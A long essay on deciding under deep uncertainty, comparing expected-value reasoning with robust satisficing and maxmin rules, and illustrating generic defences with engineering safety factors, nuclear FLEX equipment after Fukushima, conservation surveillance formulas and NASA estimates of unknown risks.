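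Given the other figures, an operator who buys the generic defence because of maximin therefore chooses as if they put *p* above 11%. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes more generally that someone who uses Wald's approach, even with the minimax rule, always chooses as if they maximised expected utility, though their preferences may still conflict with expected utility theory. A defender of expected value can reply that if the operator's choice fits only some values of *p*, the operator should say whether they find those values believable.

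This is a useful challenge, but the theorem does not help an operator choose among undominated options, and all three defences in the table are undominated. An operator who always bought whichever of the three came first in the catalogue would pass the same test. The theorem also shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not that anyone believes them or has evidence for them.

The theorem may not yield ordinary probabilities if there are infinitely many states, such as every possible rate of events. Some undominated options may then be best only for weights that add up to infinity instead of 1. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker can rank all the options consistently. EJT points to this assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, to argue that avoiding dominated options does not force anyone to maximise expected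 utility.

EJT's example of a gap in someone's preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice if the person valued the two equally, but it may not if there is a gap. An operator might similarly be unable to rank two defences, one that protects money and one that protects customers' privacy, even if one became slightly cheaper. Critics of such gaps argue that a series of trades could leave the person with something worse than they started with. EJT answers that the person can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

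The timing of a decision can also matter. Economists had shown that an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities, and who knows the price when deciding, may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which nobody who maximised expected utility would do. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that this difference disappears if the investor has to place limit orders, which are instructions given in advance to trade only at a stated price or better. The argument from complete class theorems is thus most convincing for people who choose a whole plan at the start.

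### Hidden weights in counting futures

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as RDM analysts use it. They look for a justification in principle because the methods are too new to have a record of success in long-term policy.

Their main worry is that nobody can say an option does well in "more" futures without deciding how much each future counts. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run results that it left open. They noted that ranking decisions this way is the same as weighting all results equally and scoring acceptable ones 1 and the rest 0. In the loss table, for example, the generic defence meets a requirement of 50 in all four states, and each of the others meets it in two. Ranking the options by these counts is the same as ranking them by their chance of meeting the requirement,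 assuming all four states are equally likely.

Exactly one of the states is true, so weights on them behave just like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to answer. It is awkward for people who chose robust satisficing because they thought nobody could responsibly supply probabilities.

RDM analysts could answer by counting probability distributions instead of states. Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggested this in 2003, and Lempert has traced the idea to a rule that the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966. Starr gave equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for the states and chose the option that was best under the largest number of them.

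Savage objected that if weights of this kind are the probabilities that each distribution is correct, the decision-maker can use them to average the distributions and get a single probability for each state. The operator who put a one-in-five chance on 50% and a four-in-five chance on 2% got an average of 11.6%, so they had a definite value for *p* after all.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply. The philosopher James Joyce defends a view of rational belief on which the right response to incomplete evidence is to hold a whole set of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. Weights on the members then can't be chances of being correct, so they don't average into a single probability. But writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists and nobody has found it. Anyone who describes them that way can't use this reply. Those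 who can use it still have to explain why they should give one distribution as much weight as another.

### Satisficing as approval voting

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why people who want robustness should settle for a satisfactory result, when Starr's rule is based on which option is best under each distribution. They don't think Herbert Simon's account of satisficing explains this. Simon's decision-maker examines options one after another and stops at a good enough one to avoid searching further. RDM analysts usually compare several strategies side by side, with all the results already available.

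In that setting, satisficing can permit a choice that is worse in every state. Suppose a second supplier sells the generic defence for 1 million less, so that the losses are 5, 29, 39 and 44 instead of 6, 30, 40 and 45. Both versions meet a requirement of 50 in every state, so an operator who only counts successes has no reason to prefer the cheaper one. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can be one condition of a rational choice, not the only one. The operator could first find the options that meet the requirement across the widest range of states, and then discard any that are dominated. This works well when the requirement is fixed, because a dominated option can never meet it where the better option fails. The dominated option can therefore tie for first place but can't win outright.

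In their positive argument for satisficing, they compare the distributions in the set to voters. Under Starr's rule, each distribution votes only for the option with the highest expected value, as in an election where each person has one vote. Under robust satisficing, it votes for every option whose expected value is acceptable, as in approval voting.

In elections where each person has only one vote, similar options are well known to split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters favour a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% favour a tax alone. The combined policy wins. If someone then proposes two versions of it, one with a larger subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this because people can vote for both versions. Vote splitting would be a serious problem in policy analysis, where analysts can divide almost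 any option into many slightly different ones.

Approval voting has this advantage only if voters' standards don't depend on which options are available. A fixed requirement meets this condition, but a regret limit doesn't, for the same reason that the operator's minimax-regret ranking changed when the targeted defence was no longer for sale. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed requirement over the regret measures that RDM analysts commonly use.

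They also point out that if a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret because decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. That is a real concern for officials, but it is a poor reason to overlook a disaster that would have counted as a failure under a fixed limit.

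The defence is only partial. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that other voting methods might be better than both, and some need no standard of acceptability. The comparison also relies on counting voters, so it doesn't remove the problem of hidden weights. It gives people who already accept some way of counting distributions a reason to prefer a fixed requirement.

### Acting on a set of probabilities

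The objection to Broome's advice is that relying on a single guess may hide how badly a choice could turn out. An operator who guesses that *p* is 2% buys the targeted defence and expects to lose 4.8 million. If the evidence is equally consistent with 40%, the targeted defence has an expected loss of 41.7 million at that probability, against 23.2 million for the generic defence. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main intuition behind robust decision-making is that it seems unwise to choose the best option for one guess when it would be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence allows.

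The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people's choices don't fit any single probability. Heal and Millner illustrate his point with two coins, one known to be fair and one with an unknown bias. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin, whichever side they have to bet on. But if they thought the other coin had less than an even chance of landing heads, they should prefer it for a bet on tails. Many economists treat the preference for the fair coin as a mistake. Others, including Ellsberg, think it can be a reasonable response to poor information.

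One alternative is to work with every probability distribution that the evidence allows. Heal and Millner give the example of twenty published estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In most of them, warming of less than 1°C is very unlikely and much of the probability lies between 2°C and 4.5°C, but the chance of extreme warming varies widely. The estimates rely on related data, so researchers can't treat them as independent and simply average them. They also can't check the estimates by experiment, because there is only one Earth.

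The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every distribution in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If outcomes are measured as losses, that means picking the option whose highest expected loss is smallest.

Suppose the operator's evidence allows any *p* from 1% to 15%. Each defence has its highest expected loss at 15%: 17.5 million for the targeted defence, 15.0 million for the mixed and 14.1 million for the generic. The operator buys the generic defence because its highest expected loss is the smallest. If the evidence ruled out any *p* above 7%, the same rule would lead to the targeted defence. If it allowed any value up to 100%, the highest expected losses would be 100 million, 65 million and 45 million, the same figures used under maximin.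 Better evidence about *p* thus moves the operator away from pure worst-case reasoning.

The rule's weakness is that only the most pessimistic distribution affects the choice. Heal and Millner call this extreme aversion to unknown probabilities, and ask why people shouldn't consider the best case or the average, or treat some distributions as more plausible than others. Mogensen and Thorstad object that an option's performance under moderate distributions doesn't count. A tax policy that does very well when markets fail slightly could lose to one that does a little better only in the worst case.

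Other rules have different faults. One accepts any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. This would let the operator choose any of the three defences, because each is best for some value of *p* between 1% and 15%. Economists have also proposed weighing the worst expected value against the best one. In the operator's case, this is the same as choosing a single value of *p* in that range, since all three expected losses are lowest at one end and highest at the other. The operator would therefore be relying on a best guess again. This equivalence may no longer hold if the chances of hazards A and B are also in doubt, because different defences may then have their worst results under different distributions.

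### What each side concedes

Broome says that the only sound justification he knows for expected utility theory is to defend its axioms one by one. He says there are genuine reasons for doubt, but that the theory is still "nearer to the truth than the alternatives". In *Climate Matters*, Broome (2012) accepts that expected value theory can rarely help people who are unsure what is valuable, because most theories of value have no common unit. He compares averaging across them to averaging a distance and a speed. An operator who can't decide how to weigh a leak of customers' records against a loss of money needs to settle that before any of the rules can help.

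Savage thought people should use his theory only in "small worlds", where they can foresee the consequences of each choice before they act. This limits how much his theorem supports assigning a probability to an unlisted hazard, because an operator can write down a value for *p* without being able to say what would happen.

On the other side, Lempert and colleagues agree that analysts should use ordinary probability methods to find the best option when the risks are well defined, and they used odds to make the final choice in their own work on pollution policy. Mogensen and Thorstad think robust satisficing can survive their objections, but only if its supporters revise how they usually present it. Heal and Millner doubt that anyone will find a decisive argument for or against expected utility, and think policy analysts should give some weight to both views.

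The disagreement affects the choice only when the plausible range for *p* includes values on both sides of a threshold. If everyone accepts that *p* is below 7%, the targeted defence has the lowest expected loss under every distribution in the set, and both camps should buy it. If everyone accepts that *p* is above 15%, both should buy the generic defence. If the range is 1% to 15% and the operator's best guess is 8%, the operator would buy the targeted defence on Broome's advice and the generic one under the more cautious rule. On average, the generic defence costs about 0.8 million more than the targeted one if *p* is 8%, and about 3.4 million less if *p* is 15%.

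## The engineering case: safety factors, layers and spare equipment

An operator who knows only that *p* lies between 1% and 15% needs a decision rule before choosing a defence. Engineers faced the same lack of knowledge long before anyone wrote these rules down. Nineteenth-century builders couldn't list every way a bridge might fail, so they made bridges stronger than their calculations required. Defenders of this tradition regard generic defences as ordinary good practice that needs no support from robust decision making, info-gap theory or expected value.

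### Safety factors

A safety factor is the largest load a structure can bear without failing in a particular way, divided by the load that engineers expect. People have probably always built with some strength to spare, but in *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) dates numerical safety factors to about the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

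Suppose engineers expect a small bridge to carry at most 40 tonnes and design it to carry 80, a safety factor of 2. Traffic turns out 30% heavier than they foresaw, so the load reaches 52 tonnes. The steel is 20% weaker than they assumed, reducing the bridge's capacity to 64 tonnes. A form of corrosion that nobody knew about then removes another 15%, leaving 54.4 tonnes, which is still enough to carry the load. With a safety factor of 1.5, the capacity would have fallen to 40.8 tonnes and the bridge would have collapsed.

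The engineers didn't have to predict any of these problems, because the same spare strength covered all of them. In info-gap terms, the bridge's robustness is 1.0 if only the load is uncertain, and one-third if the load and the strength may both be wrong by the same fraction. Engineers had been building in such margins for over a century before Ben-Haim described them this way.

### Failures that a probability leaves out

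According to Hansson, standard accounts of structural mechanics give safety factors five jobs. They compensate for:

- loads heavier than engineers foresaw
- materials weaker than engineers foresaw
- errors in the theory of a known type of failure
- types of failure that nobody knows about
- human mistakes, for example in the design

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary. Instead of using a safety factor, they could calculate the chance that the load on a bridge will exceed its strength, and build the cheapest bridge that keeps this chance below a target. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, report that engineers are increasingly replacing safety factors with such calculations, known as probabilistic risk assessment.

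Even for loads and materials, engineers have little data on the extremes. Suppose the heaviest load of the year averages 40 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 8. Two common statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal, imply that it will exceed 48 tonnes in roughly 15% or 16% of years. But the chance that it will exceed 80 tonnes in a given year is about 1 in 29,000 on the gamma curve and 1 in 6,300 on the lognormal. Engineers couldn't tell from a few decades of records which curve is right.

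Errors in theory, unknown types of failure and human mistakes are even harder to include in a calculation. Hansson finds it difficult to see how anyone could adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

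A defender of expected value can also recommend lifeboats, by including the possibility that the risk analysis is wrong. Suppose lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank. If the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 100,000, the lifeboats cost $1 billion per expected life saved. But if there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true chance of sinking is 1 in 10, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 and the cost per life falls to about $10 million.

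Hansson could answer that nobody has evidence for the 1%, but his own argument includes no rule for when to stop adding safety measures. A second ship following the first across the ocean would also save lives if the analysis were wrong, so an engineer who fits lifeboats but rejects the second ship has made some judgement about how likely such an error is. The lifeboat example is therefore a stronger argument against designers who treat a calculated risk as the whole risk than against Broome, who would ask them to quantify their doubts.

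According to *Reliability based structural design*, Bayesian methods should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, but in practice engineers also use other safety concepts, including design for robustness. Doorn and Hansson think probabilistic assessment is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

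### Layers of protection

Safety factors are one of many engineering safety methods. Möller and Hansson's *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Using fireproof materials makes a building inherently safer, and a bridge's spare strength is a safety reserve. The dead man's handle on a train is a safe-fail device that stops the train when the driver lets go, whether the driver has fallen asleep, fainted or jumped out. Training is a procedural safeguard.

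Engineers also put several barriers between a danger and the people it could harm. Under the Swedish plan that Hansson describes, nuclear waste would go into copper canisters, surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic assessment, the whole series of barriers would be unnecessary. But if the copper failed for a reason missing from the calculations, the clay and rock might still hold the waste, unless the same cause had damaged them too.

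The *Titanic* shows what can happen when engineers trust one barrier enough to cut back another. The ship had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four flooded. Because people believed it was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

### Forests tuned to expected sparks

Designers who remove spare capacity to improve performance may make a system more vulnerable to surprises. Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model of a forest. Each cell of a 32-by-32 grid holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if that cell holds a tree, the tree and all those connected to it burn. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold living trees after the spark.

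If trees grow at random, the yield rises with the number of trees only until most of them join into one connected mass, which a single spark can destroy. A planner who learns from past fires where sparks usually land can do much better. In one version of the model, the planner adds trees one at a time, always where the new tree gives the highest expected yield. This produces yields above 0.9, with compact stands separated by firebreaks. The stands are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare.

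The planned forest depends on sparks landing where the planner expects. If they land evenly, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets a fire spread to the next stand. A random forest yields less, but its average losses don't depend on where the sparks land.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derive a formula for calculating the trade-off in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. In a two-dimensional forest, the best area for a stand is proportional to *q* to the power −2/3, where *q* is the local density of sparks. Where sparks are eight times rarer, stands should therefore have four times the area.

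Suppose sparks are eight times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. The planner makes stands of 1 hectare in the west and 4 hectares in the east. With the same total length of firebreak, they could instead have made every stand about 1.78 hectares. The table gives the average area a fire would burn, in hectares.

| Where sparks land | Tuned stands | Equal stands |
|---|---|---|
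| Mostly in the west, as expected | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Evenly | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Mostly in the east | 3.67 | 1.78 |

The tuned forest loses 0.44 hectares less per fire than equal stands if the forecast is right, and 1.89 hectares more if the pattern reverses. Equal stands therefore have the lower expected loss if the chance of a reversal is above about 19%. If the planner is making a mistake, it is treating that chance as zero.

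Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for such designs. They see the same combination of strength and fragility in computer networks, which can cope with the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs, and in power grids, where a small fault can set off a vast blackout. These examples are suggestive, but they don't test the theory. Carlson and Doyle admit that the role of design in a real system can be hard to measure, and say the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

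The planner in the model also considers only the average yield. When Newman and colleagues made the planner averse to large losses, disastrous fires became much rarer and the average yield fell only slightly. On a 128-by-128 grid, it fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with fairly strong aversion and to 0.888 with stronger aversion. Newman and colleagues warn that the yield could fall more in other models. They only conjecture that the more cautious planner's forest would be more robust to gaps in firebreaks or sparks in unexpected places.

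Carlson and Doyle point out that engineers commonly accept less than the peak yield to protect against such problems. Their model supports this practice where conditions may differ from the forecast, but it can't show how much yield to give up, because that depends on how likely and how large the differences are.

### Portable pumps and generators after Fukushima

American nuclear plants have spent money on a generic defence against one type of accident, a loss of power and cooling. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami over 14 metres high flooded the site and knocked out all alternating-current power at five of the six reactors. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. Operators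 eventually lost the ability to cool three of the reactors, and the fuel in all three was damaged.

A year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered their owners to prepare for events more severe than the plants' designers had allowed for. Its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) defined the requirement by what plants must be able to do. They had to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel pool cool and the containment building intact, even if every reactor on the site lost all alternating-current power and normal access to the river, lake or sea that takes away its heat.

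The NRC said that a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States and that plants could safely keep running in the meantime. It still issued the order because of the uncertainty about extreme events, and judged the measures necessary for adequate protection of the public. Under the agency's rules, that judgement meant it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Owners had to comply within two refuelling cycles of submitting their plans or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

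The industry's solution was a set of portable equipment and procedures known as FLEX. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) tells planners to assume that power and cooling water have been lost, and adds: "No specific initiating event is used." The response has three phases:

1. Staff rely on equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
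2. They connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site.
3. They bring in more equipment from elsewhere, which allows them to continue indefinitely.

The guide calls for one more set of key equipment than there are reactors, so a site with two reactors would normally have at least three portable pumps. Plants must also have a main and an alternative place to connect the equipment, and enough resources on site to cope for at least 24 hours.

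Planners don't need to say what caused the blackout, but they must check that the same event won't destroy the spare equipment. The guide requires them to consider five groups of external hazards: earthquakes, floods, storms with high winds, snow and extreme cold, and extreme heat. Every plant has to plan for earthquakes, but only plants on exposed sites have to plan for floods or tornadoes. A plant at risk of flooding may store its pumps above the expected water level. A plant exposed to tornadoes may use two sheds, one north of the other, because tornadoes generally travel from the west and are less likely to hit both.

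The Institute chose these groups by going through a standard list of external hazards. It set aside some, including meteorites, landslides and toxic gas, as irrelevant or insignificant for this type of accident. Solar storms, which can disable a power grid, were not on the list. The Institute added a note that they could cause a long blackout but would not change the FLEX strategy. This is a small example of a generic defence covering a hazard missing from the original list.

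### The storm at Duane Arnold

The guide also set aside extreme straight-line winds, because the Institute did not expect them to contribute significantly to a combined loss of power and cooling water. On 10 August 2020, Iowa was hit by a derecho, a long-lasting line of thunderstorms with such winds. Power Magazine reports gusts of up to 126 miles per hour in the east of the state. The Duane Arnold nuclear plant lost outside power and its reactor shut down automatically.

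The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the chance of core damage, given the storm and its effects, at 0.08%. The nuclear safety analyst Edwin Lyman, quoted in *Fukushima 10 years later* by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, said the figure would have been nearly 1% without FLEX. By that comparison, the portable equipment removed about nine-tenths of the risk. In its slides, the NRC also says FLEX has a "significant safety benefit" in this type of event.

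This is good evidence that equipment bought without a particular cause in mind can help when a neglected hazard strikes. It is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of, because the Institute had considered straight-line winds and dismissed them. The storm didn't prove that dismissal wrong, because the plant never suffered the complete loss of power that the guide was about. Its emergency systems remained functional, according to slides for the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*.

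The estimated benefit also depends on how reliably the portable equipment would have worked, since a portable generator protects a plant only if it starts and staff can move it into place and connect it in time. NRC auditors who reviewed the industry's analysis of FLEX failures found that its method relied heavily on engineering judgement and might contain errors. They also raised concerns about common-cause failure and equipment unavailability.

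Plants were recalculating their flood hazards while they prepared their FLEX strategies. An NRC staff paper says that new methods in earlier reviews had sometimes given higher hazard levels than the plants' designers had allowed for. A pump stored above the old flood estimate might therefore be under water in a flood, when the plant needs it.

The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) extended the order's requirements to reactors generally. The agency has since come under pressure to relax its reactor safety rules more broadly. According to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), the NRC's chairman said a proposed rule would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the deployment of new reactors. NRC slides from August 2026 describe a plan to use how often events start to define which ones plants are designed for. That approach works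 best for events with a usable record, while Hansson's argument for margins concerns events without one.

### The cost and reach of a margin

Spare capacity is expensive partly because people seldom use it. *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants* describes equipment that plants paid to buy and maintain but leave idle most of the time, and examines ways to use it in normal operation. This could recover some of the cost, but a pump that is already in use or worn out when a blackout starts can't serve as a backup.

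Some safety margins in building codes are harder to see. The Technical University of Munich's *Structural design code of the 21th century* looks for "hidden safety", the extra strength that results when code writers choose simple, cautious formulas. It aims to balance safety against the cost of materials. Removing unnecessary strength would save money, but some strength that looks unnecessary may be protecting buildings against mistakes that the researchers' models don't include.

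Engineers choose the size of a safety margin largely from experience with similar structures. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that because most structures do not collapse, engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength those structures have. If a thousand bridges with a safety factor of 2 have stood for a century, the factor is probably large enough for similar bridges, but engineers can't tell from this record whether 1.6 would have been enough. The record also offers little guidance for a new type of structure.

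People may also use up a safety margin by taking more risk. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Similarly, a generous safety factor can make engineers less careful about checking a design. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about European building codes, argue that too much emphasis on safety factors disguises the greatest danger to the public, gross error in design or construction.

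A margin also protects only against problems that use up the particular reserve it provides. Engineers usually set separate safety factors for separate types of failure, such as permanent bending and metal fatigue. The bridge in the earlier example survived an unknown form of corrosion because corrosion reduced its strength, which the engineers had doubled. If a river had washed away the ground under its supports, the bridge could have fallen under a load of 10 tonnes. Hansson's claim that safety factors guard against unknown types of failure therefore holds for only some of them, and engineers can't tell in advance which kind they will meet.

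FLEX has the same limitation. Its planners assume that the reactor has shut down successfully, that the fuel pool is intact, and that no unrelated failure or attack happens at the same time. Under those assumptions, the pumps and generators can help whether the blackout began with a tsunami, a solar storm or a cause nobody has listed. They were not designed for a reactor that fails to shut down, and adding another pump would not change that.

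## Can an analysis cover a hazard it does not contain?

The planners of FLEX could ignore what had caused a blackout, but they still had to put the blackout itself into their plans. Analysts who use robust decision making, info-gap theory or expected value face the same limit. They always vary something that somebody has already put into the model, so an analyst who tested every possible value of every variable could still miss an unlisted hazard. (Info-gap theory's neglect of conditions far from the estimate is a separate problem, because the model does contain those conditions.)

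An operator can add a column labelled "unlisted hazard" to a loss table, but people disagree about whether anyone can fill it in with numbers that should affect the decision. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy tried to do so for conservation when they compared targeted monitoring with surveillance.

### A formula for spending on surprises

Suppose a conservation agency has a monitoring budget B. It spends v on targeted monitoring and the rest, B − v, on surveillance. Either programme may show managers how to deal better with a problem they already know about, and either may reveal a threat that nobody foresaw. Wintle and colleagues give the expected net benefit as

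V(v) = R[1 − (1 − q₁(v))(1 − q₂(B − v))] − fC(1 − p₁(v))(1 − p₂(B − v))

where

- R is the gain from managing the known problem better
- q₁ and q₂ are the chances that targeted monitoring and surveillance, respectively, deliver that gain
- f is the probability that an unforeseen threat emerges
- C is the loss if neither programme detects the threat
- p₁ and p₂ are the chances that targeted monitoring and surveillance, respectively, detect the threat if it emerges

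The first half of the formula is the gain multiplied by the chance that at least one programme delivers it. The second half is the expected loss from an unforeseen threat that both programmes miss. R and C must be in the same unit, such as money, tons of fish or number of species saved. All four chances are zero if the agency spends nothing, and never fall as it spends more.

If the agency puts the whole budget into targeted monitoring, q₂ and p₂ are zero and the net benefit is Rq₁ − fC(1 − p₁). If it puts everything into surveillance, the net benefit is Rq₂ − fC(1 − p₂). Surveillance is the better of the two when fC(p₂ − p₁) is greater than R(q₁ − q₂), or

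p₂ − p₁ > (R/fC)(q₁ − q₂)

The left side is the advantage of surveillance in detecting surprises. The right side is the advantage of targeted monitoring on the known problem, multiplied by the ratio of the gain R to the expected loss fC. If targeted monitoring is 60 percentage points more likely to deliver the gain and R is half of fC, surveillance must be more than 30 points more likely to detect a surprise. If R is ten times fC, a 10-point advantage for targeted monitoring on the known problem is enough to rule out spending everything on surveillance, even if surveillance would detect every surprise.

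The condition also applies to defences if, for each defence, q is the share of listed harm it prevents and p is the share of unlisted harm it prevents, and R is the expected loss from listed hazards. Solving for f gives a break-even probability like the operator's.

Researchers disagree about whether p₂ is larger than p₁. Surveillance usually covers more species, a wider area and a longer period, which should help. But scientists can't calculate a survey's power to test a hypothesis that nobody has formed, so Wintle and colleagues accept that supporters of surveillance can't demonstrate its value in the usual statistical way.

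The formula also has no term for confirming a threat that someone else has noticed, which surveillance did for white-nose syndrome. When the disease began killing bats in the eastern United States, property owners noticed it first, and researchers then used existing counts of threatened bats to establish how far and how fast the populations were falling. The formula also overstates the benefit of detection, because it assumes that a threat causes no loss once either programme detects it. White-nose syndrome was still devastating bat populations when the paper appeared.

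### Where the benefit comes from in the insect example

Wintle and colleagues illustrate the formula with the invented example of a threatened insect with about 200 colonies. Better management of known threats would add 10 colonies (R = 10). An unforeseen disaster with a probability of 0.01 would destroy 100 (C = 100), so the expected loss if nobody detects it is one colony.

The chance that targeted monitoring delivers the 10 colonies levels off at 0.8 once the agency spends about $60,000 on it, while the chance for surveillance levels off at about 0.3. Surveillance detects more unforeseen disasters at every level of spending, but even with $100,000 it detects only about 5% of them.

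With a budget of $100,000, targeted monitoring alone gives an expected net benefit of 7.0 colonies and surveillance alone gives 2.05. The agency does best by spending about 57% of the budget on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance. With a budget below about $70,000, it should spend everything on targeted monitoring.

The main reason to spend 43% of the money on surveillance is that it gives the agency a second chance to solve the known problem. Detecting surprises adds much less. The paper does not separate the two benefits, but a reader can do so with its formula. If both programmes reach their ceilings, the chance that at least one delivers the 10 colonies is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, compared with 0.80 for targeted monitoring alone. The extra 0.06 is worth about 0.6 colonies. Detecting surprises adds at most 5% of the one colony that the agency expects to lose, or 0.05 colonies.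 The second chance therefore provides over nine-tenths of the benefit of adding surveillance, and a manager who thought that surprises never happened would probably still divide the budget.

These figures would almost never justify spending everything on surveillance. The difference in detection is at most 0.05 and the difference on the known problem is 0.5, so fC would have to exceed 100 colonies. Only 200 colonies exist, so even an unforeseen disaster that killed all of them would have to be more likely than not.

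We can learn little about real surveillance from the example, because its numbers are invented. But it suggests checking whether the listed hazards alone justify the expense of a generic defence. For instance, a company that pays staff to approve its agent's changes may gain mostly from the ordinary mistakes they catch. If so, it can justify the expense by its listed hazards and treat protection against unlisted ones as a bonus.

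### Whether a surprise with a known rate is still a surprise

In a 2010 review, Sniedovich objected that the formula treats "unknown unknowns", the paper's term for threats nobody has thought of, exactly like known ones. He argued that a threat isn't unknown if an analyst can reliably estimate how often it will emerge, what it will cost and how likely a programme is to detect it. He compared the method to a recipe for catching a red koala: catch any koala, and if it isn't red, paint it red. He suggested that the title should have referred to "known unknowns".

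Wintle and colleagues had already replied to this objection in their paper. They agree that nobody can predict a particular surprise, but they point out that people can count past ones. A wildlife agency could look up how often it had to pay for urgent, unplanned action against a new threat. Epidemiologists could count the new diseases that emerged over 20 years and measure how long each one spread before anyone detected it. By comparing those delays with spending on surveillance, they could also estimate p. Wintle and colleagues think an agency or a scientific discipline could estimate f to within a factor of ten, and they would estimate costs the same way.

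Their reply answers part of the objection. A proofreader can estimate how many misprints remain in a book from the number found in similar books, without knowing what they are. But the proofreader can't correct a misprint before finding it. Similarly, a company that expects one unlisted failure every ten years can't design a targeted defence against it.

Sniedovich's complaint that the model has no quality control is better founded. An analyst can enter any values of f, C and p and will always get a recommended budget. He accepts that some estimates fall between good and worthless, but the paper offers no test for telling good estimates from worthless ones.

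He also quotes Frank Knight, who explained that some uncertainty has no probabilities because it is usually "impossible to form a group of instances". The proofreader can form such a group because one misprint is much like another. A count of past surprises is useful only if the next surprise resembles them in the ways that matter. Wintle and colleagues partly concede this when they say that people who set up a programme to monitor cave-hibernating bats have already decided which surprises might be relevant.

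Even a good count may be too rough to settle a decision. The operator's choice between three defences changes at 8.5% and again at 11%, so an estimate of between 3% and 30% would not rule out any of them. The same tenfold uncertainty makes little difference in the insect example. If f could be anything from 0.003 to 0.03, and the disaster could destroy all 200 colonies, detecting surprises would still add at most about 0.3 colonies.

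### Rates of surprise in rockets and reactors

Engineers have looked to the history of complex machines for better estimates of risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, written for NASA by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares the risks that analysts could identify with those that later became apparent.

Their most detailed case is the Space Shuttle. After *Columbia* was lost, NASA analysts built a full risk model and used it to work out how dangerous each earlier launch had been. Just before the 25th flight, in which *Challenger* broke apart, the chance of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown.

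New rockets show a similar pattern. They failed on 28% of their first five launches, compared with 7% of all launches. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three in about 15,000 years of operation, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, to causes the study did not cover.

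They conclude that, in complex systems with little operating experience, unknown and underestimated risks together are typically about four times as large as the known risk. But the ratio was close to zero for the Delta rocket, whose designers started from an earlier rocket and replaced its unreliable parts. It was about nine for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure during the Cold War.

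The operator could use such a ratio to estimate *p*. In years without an unlisted hazard, the listed ones have a combined chance of 10%. If unlisted hazards are as likely as the listed ones, *p* is about 9% and the mixed defence has the lowest expected loss. If they are four times as likely, *p* is about 29% and the generic defence is clearly better. The operator should buy the targeted defence if the ratio is below about 0.9 and the generic one if it is above about 1.2. If the operator's true ratio were four, a rough estimate would be enough to choose the generic defence.

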